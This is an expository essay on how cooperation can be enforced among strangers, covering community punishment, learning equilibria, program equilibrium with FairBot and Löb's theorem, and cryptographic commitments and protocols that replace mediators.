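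The breakdown of cooperation spreads only if victims have a reason to cheat their next partners. Suppose Bo cheats Ann, who is very patient. If Ann cheats her next partner, she gains a little at once but speeds up the collapse of a community she has to live in. She may prefer to absorb the loss and keep cooperating, and if everyone would do that, Bo would go unpunished. Patience can therefore weaken the threat of punishment in a community, even though it strengthens the threat between two parties. Glenn Ellison (1994) found that a random signal seen by everyone helps. The whole community can use it to return to cooperation at the same moment, so the punishment need not last forever.

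Contagion also makes mistakes more harmful. If each of 1,000 members has a 0.1% chance of defecting by accident in a given round, at least one will do so in about 63% of rounds. Fudenberg points out that existing models cannot show how well community enforcement under noise compares with other arrangements, such as lasting partnerships or small groups. That comparison matters if shunning is meant to replace a state. In laboratory experiments with repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, people in fixed pairs came to cooperate, but people whose partners changed at random did not.

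Cooperation is much easier to sustain if members can see something about a stranger's past. Kandori's other main result is a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change with their conduct. *Enforcing social norms* (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019) shows that anonymous players can cooperate without such information in games well beyond the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its equilibrium begins with a trust-building phase, during which one side of the market passes up short-run gains from cheating. Everyone has to know about this phase in advance, so the result does not explain how strangers would come to share the norm.

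### How agents might learn an equilibrium

Even two agents face this problem, because an equilibrium helps Ann and Bo only if they expect each other to play the same one. They could discuss which one to play, but then they would have to bargain over how to divide the gains. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) asked whether agents could reach an equilibrium just by playing.

Kalai and Lehrer studied coherent agents, who start with probabilities over each other's possible strategies, update them after every round, and play the best response to those beliefs. The beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each agent gives some positive probability, however small, to what the other actually does. Kalai and Lehrer proved that under this condition, the agents' predictions become accurate and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium of the repeated game. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian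 Learning in Repeated Games*, describes the condition as a weaker form of the coordination in beliefs that equilibrium requires.

The condition can hold and still leave the agents badly off. Suppose δ is 0.9, and Ann thinks that Bo will either follow the grim trigger or always defect. Cooperating until he defects is worth 30 to her if he follows the grim trigger and 9 if he always defects. Defecting from the start is worth 14 and 10 respectively. So she cooperates only if she gives the grim trigger a probability of at least 1/17, or about 6%. If both agents start with the same prior and give it 5%, both defect forever and get 1 a round. This happens even though each gave a 95% probability to what the other did, and predicts the other perfectly after the first round.

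Reasonable beliefs may not contain a grain of truth at all, because no belief can learn to predict every opponent. For any forecasting rule Ann uses, there is a strategy that plays Left whenever she gives Left a probability of 50% or less, and Right otherwise, so her forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Her beliefs must therefore leave out some strategies, ideally only far-fetched ones.

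In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) found that this often fails. In his example, two players repeatedly show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player has a list of three strategies the other might use, which are always showing heads, always showing tails, and tossing a fair coin every round. These beliefs are easy to learn from, but the best response to them is to watch the first round and then choose whichever side wins against what the other player showed. That strategy is not on the list, so each player does something the other had ruled out. Adding more complicated strategies to the list does not help, because the best response becomes more complicated too. Nachbar proved that this conflict arises for any suitably even-handed list, at least when players are impatient. His proof covers every game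 where neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives.

The theorem does not apply to Ann and Bo's choice of whether to keep an agreement, because that choice is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which defection is dominant. It does apply to the Battle of the Sexes, in which two parties want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. That game is much closer to the problem of choosing one of many equilibria.

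Norman replies that players need to be able to learn only the paths of play that optimising players would follow, not every possible path. If Ann and Bo keep failing to coordinate, at least one of them is ignoring an obvious improvement, and Ann need not prepare for an opponent who harms himself to frustrate her. This removes Nachbar's obstacle in many coordination games, but not in the coin game, where the player who frustrates Ann is serving his own interests.

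Prediction becomes difficult again when goals are private. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) replaced the money in the coin game with treats such as ice cream and milk shakes, so that neither player knew exactly how much the other valued winning. A rational player randomises only when both choices are worth exactly the same to them, and for values drawn at random this has probability zero. So the players never randomise. If each could predict the other's choice, the loser would switch and falsify the prediction. Foster and Young proved that in such games some player never learns to predict the other, whatever their beliefs and however far ahead they plan. Post-humans who shared every fact about the world but kept their utility functions private could have the same problem.

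*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solved Kalai and Lehrer's problem in a general form. Its class of strategies includes everything a computer program could play and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. This would normally cause an endless regress, with Ann simulating Bo simulating Ann. The agents instead consult a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about what any program will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. When a program would do the opposite of whatever the oracle predicted, the oracle answers at random. Nachbar's theorem does not apply, because some strategies in the class randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy in it can follow. Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because their argument needs payoffs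 that can vary by any real number.

Every agent has to use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They suggest that this might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. No program can compute the oracle exactly, though one can approximate it ever more closely, with no way to tell how close the approximation is. The result proves that rational agents can consistently hold beliefs that include one another as possibilities. But much of the coordination comes from the shared oracle, and post-humans who began separately would have no obvious way to acquire one.

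Two other recent papers assume the grain of truth. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses it to show that agents who treat themselves as part of the world they predict can predict themselves and one another consistently. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) derives equilibrium play from agents' ability to update on what opponents do and to learn to respond well, but it excludes the games that Norman found intractable.

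A prior that rules nothing out is no substitute for this assumption. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), an agent with such a prior can stay with the worse of two options forever, because its prior links the two and it keeps waiting for that option to reveal something about the other. In another of the paper's examples, three players settle permanently into play that is not an equilibrium, however patient they are.

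### Computing an equilibrium

Agents could skip the learning if each worked out an equilibrium in advance. This is manageable for two players, since Littman and Stone (2005) gave an algorithm based on the folk theorem's threats. For three or more, Christian Borgs and colleagues (2010) argued in *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* that repetition makes the task no easier. They added a player to an arbitrary one-round game so that any method for finding an approximate equilibrium of the new game, when repeated, could also be used to find one of the original game. Computer scientists widely believe that no fast general method exists for finding approximate equilibria of one-round games.

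In *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013), Halpern, Pass and Seeman accepted the proof by Borgs and colleagues but changed two of its assumptions. In the original proof, players could deviate in ways that no feasible computer could work out, and they had no memory of their earlier calculations. Halpern, Pass and Seeman instead limited the players' computing power and gave them some memory, and could then find an approximate equilibrium quickly.

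Punishing one player among several is the hard part, because the punishers may need to randomise together in a pattern the culprit cannot predict, yet can communicate only through moves the culprit sees. They use those moves to send one another an encrypted random number, which each feeds into the same formula to generate the same sequence of moves. The sequence looks random to the culprit. This works if there is a secure form of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secrets in full view of others.

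Punishing forever might hurt the punishers, which would make it an empty threat, so Halpern and colleagues also gave a version with shorter punishments. In that version the players change their keys regularly, because a culprit might happen to be running a program that already contains the right key.

Logically omniscient agents could not use this method. The private key follows logically from the public one, so the culprit would know it and could predict the punishment. But such agents would not need a fast method, since they could work out every equilibrium instantly. Agents with limited computing power can use the encryption, but they must all run the same algorithm, because another algorithm might select a different equilibrium.

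## Can a contract written as a program bind its parties?

Retaliation works only if Ann and Bo will deal with each other again. If they meet only once, they might still avoid mutual defection by handing the decision to programs that can read each other's code before acting. Bo could then submit a program that cooperates only if Ann's program will cooperate in return, which would give Ann a reason to submit one that does.

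Tennenholtz (2004) made this idea precise in *Program Equilibrium*. Each party submits a program that takes the text of the other party's program as input and outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither party could get a higher payoff by changing only its own program. This is the usual definition of an equilibrium, except that the parties choose programs instead of moves.

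### Cooperating only with exact copies

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann and Bo both submit it, the texts match and each gets 3. If Bo submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching programs, so they cooperate even though they play only one round.

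The same device works for any number of parties and any game. The shared program lists the move each party has agreed to make and the moves by which the others can hold that party to its minimax payoff. If one party submits a different text, the others' programs make the moves that hold it to that payoff. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can therefore give any payoffs that the parties could reach by choosing their moves independently, as long as no party gets less than its minimax payoff.

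This resembles the folk theorem for long agreements, but the players don't have to be patient, and they need no incentive to punish because the program carries out the punishment regardless. Programs can therefore sustain worse outcomes too. In the game where three players each press one of two buttons, no self-enforcing arrangement gave them an average payoff below 1/4, but programs can hold all three players' payoffs at 0. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shared program could enforce the same lopsided split as a long agreement, 1.2 for Ann and 4.2 for Bo, by making Ann always cooperate and Bo cooperate with probability 0.4. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so Ann and Bo still have to choose among the possible equilibria.

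A test for identical text is also brittle. In episode *49* (Filan 2026) of a podcast on AI safety, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program would make both defect. So would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Parties who can talk beforehand can agree on a text, but strangers who wrote their programs at different times cannot. Looser tests are easy to fool. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many entries looked for a particular word in the opponent's code, and he believes the winner contained the right words but defected anyway.

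### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A program could avoid this brittleness by working out what the other program will do, however that program is written. FairBot, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

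Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so one might expect both proof searches to fail because neither program can go first. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them got it wrong at first or gave an invalid argument.

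The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The programs search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. These axioms can express facts about programs and proofs once each has a code number. □P means "P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem is that if Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P, then it also proves P.

Now let A stand for "Ann's FairBot cooperates with Bo's" and B for "Bo's FairBot cooperates with Ann's". Their code may differ.

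1. Ann's program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so □B → A. In the same way, □A → B.
2. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic can prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, it can also prove "A and B".
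6. Each program's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Suppose that Peano Arithmetic proves □P → P. There is a sentence S that is provably equivalent to "□S → P". If S has a proof, then □S → P has one too. So does □S, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that arithmetic can reproduce. Combining these gives a proof of P, so P is true by the supposition. This argument proves □S → P, which is equivalent to S. S therefore has a proof, so □S is provable, and P follows.

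Mutual defection would have been just as consistent with FairBot's code. Two FairBots cooperate because each is written to cooperate when it finds a proof that the other will. If each program instead cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, both would defect and get 1 each, even though this rule sounds more trusting. The proof uses the same six steps, with defection in place of cooperation.

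FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 3 when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. Like Danielson's program, it cooperates only with those who would otherwise punish it. The second proof needs a slightly stronger set of axioms, which must include the assumption that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. To prove that a FairBot would defect against a defector, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search would fail. But if Peano Arithmetic contained a contradiction, it would prove everything, and the search would succeed.

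### What a limited search costs

A real program can't search for a proof forever. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and used it to show that two FairBots that consider every proof of up to k symbols will cooperate once k is large enough. The length of the proof they need grows roughly with the number of digits in k, so when k is large the proof is well within the limit. The result also holds for programs with different limits and designs, provided that each program's limit rises with the length of the other's code.

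Critch's theorem guarantees that some k is large enough but does not give a value. Trying every possible proof would also be hopeless, since even an alphabet of ten symbols allows 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 100 symbols. The parties could instead find the proof with a better method and supply it with their programs, since checking a proof takes far less work than finding it. The programs would have to be written to accept proofs supplied this way.

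*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) identified another difficulty, which is that proving another program's search will fail can take a longer proof than any the search covers. Suppose instead that whenever a search through proofs of up to k symbols fails, its failure can be proved within k symbols. Consider a program that searches up to k symbols for a proof that it will itself defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and the program defects. By the supposition, a proof of this fits within k symbols, but then the search would have found it, which is a contradiction.

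A proof that a search fails can therefore be longer than any proof the search considered, and nobody knows in general how much longer. PrudentBot relies on such proofs. It cooperates with itself and with FairBot when searches are unlimited, but for limited searches, Duclaux and colleagues could show only that it does so if the proof of failure is short enough, and that otherwise both sides defect.

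Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs, and settled what happens when a limited FairBot meets its mirror image. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs, each turns into the other. The same swap turns any proof the programs might find into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot must defect and the mirror image must cooperate. With Ann and Bo's payoffs, FairBot gets 5 and the mirror image gets 0, however long they search for proofs.

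They also corrected a published mistake about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other's defection. Earlier researchers expected it to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but if its proof search is large enough, it defects against everyone. A proof that the program will defect also proves the statement "if it cooperates, the other defects", because the "if" part is false. Such a proof would therefore make the program defect, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. So experts can misjudge even a precise one-line contract. Logically omniscient parties would not make this mistake, but others would have to verify even a short contract before signing it.

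### Simulating the other party

Ann's program could avoid proofs by running Bo's program to see what it does. But if Bo's program does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. When two such programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without starting another, and each program above it copies that move, so both cooperate. Each chain of simulations takes an average of 1/ε runs.

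If ε is too large, Bo can exploit the outright cooperation. Suppose Ann submits Oesterheld's program and Bo submits one that always defects. Ann's program cooperates with probability ε, so Bo's expected payoff is

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε,

which is no better than the 3 from cooperating when ε is at most 1/2.

Bo may do better by defecting only some of the time. Suppose his program cooperates with probability q. Ann's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and Bo's expected payoff works out as

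3 − (1 − q)(2 − 4ε − (1 − ε)q).

With ε = 1/2 and q = 1/2, this is 3.125, so he gains by deviating. Ruling out every such deviation requires 2 − 4ε ≥ (1 − ε)q for all q below 1, so ε must be at most 1/3.

With ε = 1/3, each chain takes three runs on average. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises the average to 100 runs but makes the program safer. It then gets 0.99 against a constant defector, where FairBot would get 1.

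Simulation has the practical advantage that Ann's program does not need to understand Bo's. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, but another program can still run it. They also treat the nested simulations as an imaginary repeated game, in which Oesterheld's program resembles tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.

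The method has problems with three parties. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise simulates the two others, so each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε more. If ε is below 1/2, this average is above one and the simulations can multiply without end. Simulating only one of the other parties, chosen at random, prevents this but can leave it unclear who is to blame. Suppose only Ann can fine Bo or Dov, and Bo defects in a simulation run by her program. He may have defected unprovoked, or he may have been punishing Dov for defecting in a deeper simulation, so Ann doesn't know whom to fine.

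Cooper and colleagues solved both problems by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each program simulates everyone in the earlier rounds, so the simulations must end and all the programs use the same history. These programs can reach any feasible payoffs above everyone's minimax. Without shared random numbers, simulation cannot reach all the payoffs that Tennenholtz's exact-copy programs can. So parties who rely on simulation may need to agree on a source of randomness that none of them controls.

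### Which programs cooperate with one another

Designers might choose different methods, so it matters whether their programs can cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) showed that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another. The table gives the move each program on the left makes, assuming unlimited proof searches.

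| | Exact copy | FairBot | PrudentBot | Simulator | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | C | D | D | D | D | D |
| **FairBot** | D | C | C | C | C | D |
| **PrudentBot** | D | C | C | C | D | D |
| **Simulator** | D* | C | C | C | C | D* |

C means that the program cooperates and D that it defects. The asterisk marks cases in which the simulator still cooperates with probability ε.

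FairBot can cooperate with the simulator because the simulator copies its move. If FairBot could prove that the simulator will cooperate, FairBot would cooperate, and the simulator would too. Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that both will cooperate. Because the simulator sometimes cooperates even with a constant defector, PrudentBot has to be adjusted slightly to accept an opponent that defects against one with probability at least 1 − ε.

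These results are encouraging for strangers, because three quite different methods lead to the same outcome without the parties agreeing on a text beforehand. But they cover only a few simple programs in one game. Oesterheld acknowledges in Filan's interview that researchers have no formal definition of the robustness they want. For example, it is unclear how a program should treat one that cooperates 95% of the time.

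### Contracts that depend on other contracts

Economists reached similar results by studying conditional commitments. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a working paper behind a theorem that Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet published in 2010, gives ordinary legal contracts as one example and price-matching promises as a less benign one. If every shop promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop can win customers by undercutting the others, and charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for all of them, at their customers' expense.

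In the 2010 theorem, each of two parties chooses a device that sets its move according to the device the other has chosen. With suitable devices, they can reach any feasible payoffs that give each at least its minimax payoff. Each party may also decline to commit, so nobody has to force them into the arrangement.

Such contracts may be circular, because what Ann's contract requires depends on Bo's, which depends on Ann's. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes (2012) gave every contract a code number, so that a contract can specify its party's move as a function of the other contracts' numbers. This makes references between contracts as well defined as statements about whole numbers, but Critch notes that no computer could carry out all the contracts this allows. Peters and Szentes also found that when parties have private information, these contracts can support fewer outcomes than a central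 designer could.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026) proposed a much simpler scheme in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*. Each party puts a deposit into a smart contract, together with a rule, called a reaction function, that fixes its move for each move the others might make. Nobody can change the rule afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only four possible rules are to cooperate regardless, defect regardless, match the other's move, or do the opposite.

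Suppose Ann and Bo both commit to matching. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit their rules. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the parties get the outcome they both prefer, which is mutual cooperation, so each gets 3. If Bo switches to defecting regardless, only mutual defection fits, and he gets 1. If he switches to doing the opposite of what Ann does, no outcome fits both rules, which Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume is worse for him than any outcome that could be carried out. Matching is also safe for Ann, because it never leaves her with less than 1.

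The same ambiguity arose with two FairBots, where Löb's theorem resolved it. Here the paper resolves it by assumption. In practice, a further contract resolves it by collecting everyone's rules, working out an outcome that fits them, and making the payments. All the parties have to accept this contract and how it chooses the outcome. If they disagree about which outcome is best, as in the Battle of the Sexes, matching is no longer an equilibrium under the paper's definition.

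The approach suits shared investments particularly well, because the deposit can itself be the investment. Suppose three parties each commit to investing the average of what the other two invest, rounded down to a whole number. All three can then invest the maximum. If one of them instead commits to investing nothing, the remaining two must each invest half of what the other invests, rounded down. They can both do this only by investing zero, so the free rider gets nothing from them. Bo's month of work is harder to handle, because he can't deposit the work itself.

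### Why no test works on every program

A contract that responds to another program requires a way to predict what that program will do. No method can do this for every program. Suppose a test could always determine correctly whether any given program would cooperate with any given opponent. Bo could write a program that runs the test on itself and then does the opposite of the result, so the test would be wrong about Bo's program.

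Rice's theorem extends this to every question about what programs do, except those with the same answer for all programs. Cooper and colleagues had to work around this limit because they wanted to know whether a simulated program's move depended on its private random numbers. No test can always determine that, so their program checks whether the simulated program reads those numbers at all. This check always gives an answer, but it treats some harmless programs as suspect.

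Contracts can be written with the same kind of caution. FairBot defects against any program it can't prove will cooperate, including some that would have cooperated. The parties can also agree to write only programs that are easy to analyse. Tennenholtz used a language without loops, in which every program finishes. Rice's theorem rules out a contract that deals correctly with every possible counterparty, but not contracts among parties willing to keep their programs simple.

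Parties whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical parameters might not be able to keep things that simple. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) studies a model in which each party's probability of cooperating depends on its own parameter and, to a degree γ, on the other party's. Suppose Ann and Bo each start with a 50% chance of cooperating and adjust their own parameters to increase their own payoffs. Cooperating lowers Ann's payoff by 2 if Bo cooperates and by 1 if he defects, or 1.5 on average. Bo's cooperation raises her payoff by 3 if she cooperates and by 4 if she defects, or 3.5 on average. When Ann adjusts her parameter to make herself slightly more likely to cooperate, Bo's probability of cooperating rises by γ times as much as hers. The change benefits her if 3.5γ is above 1.5, and the same is true for Bo, so both become more likely to cooperate,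 at least at first, when γ is above 3/7.

This works without proofs, but the model assumes that Bo responds to Ann's parameter from the start and that each party has full access to the other's parameters. When Todorov and colleagues let neural networks learn how strongly to respond, starting from no response, the networks did not reliably reach the cooperative arrangement.

### The code must be the code that runs

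All these programs depend on seeing the right code. Duclaux and colleagues examined programs that have only partial information about their opponent, such as which company built it. Each program receives a probability for each possible opponent instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the probability is high enough that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with if it recognised them.

They tested this with eight programs in a Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, on a scale from 0 to 1. In their main series, programs that required a probability of 50% could sustain full cooperation once transparency reached 0.14. Those that required 80% needed 0.48, and those that required certainty needed full transparency. In simulated populations where successful programs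 spread, every population at or above the threshold ended in full cooperation, and none below it did.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about how long a proof that a search failed must be, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still sustained full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The parties also knew the complete list of possible programs, which strangers would not know.

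Duclaux and colleagues proved a result that doesn't depend on these details. A party has undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its counterparty but makes any move the party likes. If both parties have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither party randomises over programs are exactly the pure equilibria of the original game, those in which neither party randomises over moves.

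To prove this, suppose Ann and Bo have submitted programs that cooperate. Bo replaces his with a lookalike that defects. Ann's program receives the same information as before, so it still cooperates, and Bo gets 5 instead of 3. The original pair was not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out any outcome in which either party would prefer to change its move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

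High transparency is therefore not enough if the hidden part of a program determines whether it cooperates. Ann might test Bo's program on a million cases and find that it cooperates every time, but it could still defect in the real transaction. As Duclaux and colleagues note, testing deters this only if the program can't distinguish the tests from the transaction.

For a program to bind Bo, the code he shows Ann must be the code that runs, and he must be unable to change it until he has done what he promised. A proof about the code is useless if he can replace the code afterwards. He must also be unable to ignore the program's output. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs only determines the parties' moves and need not have the authority to carry them out. If Bo's program outputs "cooperate" but he can still defect, Ann has only a statement of his intentions. Gauthier's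 constrained maximisers faced the same difficulty, since they needed dispositions that they could not abandon at the last moment.

Perfect reasoning wouldn't protect Ann if Bo showed her one program and ran another. If she were logically omniscient, she would know everything that follows from the code he showed her, without searching for proofs, but she would learn nothing about the code he ran instead.

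Bo could reduce the problem by committing only a deposit. A short program that controls the deposit is much easier to inspect than Bo's whole mind, and he can keep changing his mind as long as he can't change the program. The program will bind him only up to the value of the deposit. Ann also still needs evidence that the program he showed her is the one controlling it.

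## What can cryptography replace, and what does it assume?

Ann and Bo could avoid the problem of hidden code by having someone they both trust hold Bo's deposit, run the program he showed Ann, and pay out according to its output. That person would be a trusted third party, someone outside the agreement whom all parties rely on to carry out a step honestly. Trusted third parties also witness signatures, keep sealed envelopes, check accounts and hand over goods. Cryptography can do some of these jobs completely and others only in part.

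### Signatures, commitments and proofs

With a digital signature scheme, Bo makes a pair of matching numbers called keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. Bo needs the private key to sign a contract, but anyone can check the signature with the public key. Carla the arbitrator can therefore confirm that the holder of the private key agreed to the contract, without having watched Bo sign it. She still needs another way to know that the key belongs to Bo.

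A sealed commitment can replace a person who keeps an envelope shut. Suppose Ann and Bo want to toss a coin by message. Ann picks heads or tails, adds a long random number, and sends Bo a hash of the two together, which is a short string computed from them. Bo guesses, and Ann then reveals her choice and the random number so that he can check them against the hash. A good hash function makes it impractical to work backwards from the string or to find two texts that produce the same one, so Bo can't read Ann's choice before he guesses and Ann can't change it afterwards.

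Commitments can also restrain a dishonest auctioneer. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. An auctioneer who sees bids of 100 and 60 can add a false bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 60. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one example of a mediator cheating. If everyone seals their bids, the auctioneer learns them too late to choose a false bid based on them. The auctioneer could still submit several sealed false bids and open only the most useful one, unless anyone who refuses to open a bid loses a deposit.

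A commitment scheme can fail through bad design even if the mathematical problem behind it is as hard as believed. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published schemes and found eight that failed, all because of flaws in what the designers had built on top of the hard problem. One was a commitment scheme whose commitments could be opened to any message, so Ann could have revealed either heads or tails.

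A zero-knowledge proof can replace an auditor who confirms a fact about private records without revealing them. In the standard example, Ann wants to prove to Bo that she can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, without showing him how.

1. Ann swaps the three colours around at random and sends Bo a sealed commitment to the colour of each country.
2. Bo picks one border.
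3. Ann opens the commitments for the two countries that share it, and Bo checks that their colours differ.
4. They repeat this many times, with a fresh swap of the colours each time.

Bo sees only two different colours in a random order each round, so he learns nothing about the colouring. But if Ann had no valid colouring, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, Bo would have at least a 1% chance of catching her in each round, and her chance of escaping detection for 1,000 rounds would be at most about 1 in 23,000. The same method works for any claim whose proof is easy to check, because a computer can translate such claims into map-colouring problems. The method can prove statements about the records, but it cannot show that the records match the physical world.

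Proofs of this kind can also show that a particular program produced a particular output. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that existing methods could do this for neural networks as large as GPT-2, an early language model, with an overhead of 10 to 20 times the normal running time. It takes less computation for a special chip to sign a statement of what code it has loaded, but then Ann has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Agents who want to keep their code private might instead let a mediator inspect and vouch for it. Sun and colleagues object that the mediator could take bribes to lie without risk, because no single agent could show that the mediator had cheated.

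### Computing together and replacing a mediator

Parties can also compute a result from private information without revealing that information to anyone. Suppose Ann, Bo and Dov have savings of 20, 35 and 10, and want to know the total, which they know is below 100. Each splits their number into three random parts that add up to it after any hundreds are dropped from the sum, then keeps one part and gives one to each of the others.

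| | Part for Ann | Part for Bo | Part for Dov |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's 20** | 71 | 14 | 35 |
| **Bo's 35** | 8 | 60 | 67 |
| **Dov's 10** | 52 | 90 | 68 |
| **Column total** | 31 | 64 | 70 |

Each person announces the total of their own column. The three totals add up to 165, so the answer is 65. Bo has seen only random-looking parts of Ann's number and learns nothing about it beyond what the answer reveals. More elaborate versions can compute anything a program can, and still work when some parties lie.

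Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin (2000) used joint computation to replace a mediator, a trusted third party who privately recommends a move to each player. Suppose Ann and Bo both want to use the same radio channel, and each can push ahead or yield.

| | Bo yields | Bo pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Ann pushes** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

If they choose at random without help, in equilibrium each pushes half the time and gets an average of 2.5. A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes other than mutual pushing, each with probability 1/3, and telling each player only their own move. If Ann hears "push", she knows Bo will yield, so she obeys. If she hears "yield", Bo is equally likely to yield or push, so yielding and pushing are both worth 2.5 and she has no reason to disobey. Each player gets an average of 3⅓.

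In the protocol by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, Ann shuffles the three pairs of moves, encrypts every move with her key and sends Bo the list. Bo picks a pair and scrambles the encryption of Ann's move so that she can't tell which pair it came from, and she decrypts it. He also adds a random number to his own encrypted move, so that when Ann decrypts it, only he can recover his move. Both use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they followed the steps.

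Ann learns her move first, so she might refuse to continue if it is "yield". If she does, Bo pushes, and she gets at most 1 instead of the 2.5 she could expect by continuing. This threat is credible because Bo is happy to push when he expects Ann to yield. In other games, punishing Ann might hurt Bo so much that she wouldn't believe he would do it.

A mediator who only recommends moves cannot help in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the mediator recommends. Replacing the mediator with a cryptographic protocol does not change this.

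### How many parties it takes

With more than two parties, several might cheat together. Ittai Abraham, Danny Dolev, Rica Gonen and Joseph Halpern (2006) studied n parties who can send one another private messages. They allowed for up to k parties who coordinate to benefit themselves, and up to t more who might do anything at all, because they are faulty or have unknown goals. They proved that messages can replace a mediator whenever

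n > 3k + 3t.

A group of 100 can therefore tolerate any mixture of up to 33 such parties. Two parties meet the bound only when k and t are both zero, which assumes that neither will deviate. Even k = 1 and t = 0 requires n to be above 3.

If Bo tells Ann that Dov promised one thing, and Dov says he promised another, Ann can't tell which of them is lying. Signatures would help, because Bo would have to produce the promise with Dov's signature on it. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2008) proved matching lower bounds on the number of parties needed under different conditions, and cryptography reduces that number considerably.

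| What the parties have | Condition | Needed for k = 1, t = 0 | Needed for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 7 |
| Also known utilities and a way to punish | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 6 |
| Private messages and public announcements* | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography* | n > k + 3t | 2 | 5 |
| Cryptography and an agreed list of public keys* | n > k + t | 2 | 3 |

Results marked with an asterisk are only approximate, so a party might still gain a tiny amount by deviating. The cryptographic results also assume that the parties have limited computing power. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin could get their result with only two players because they accepted an approximate result and made this assumption.

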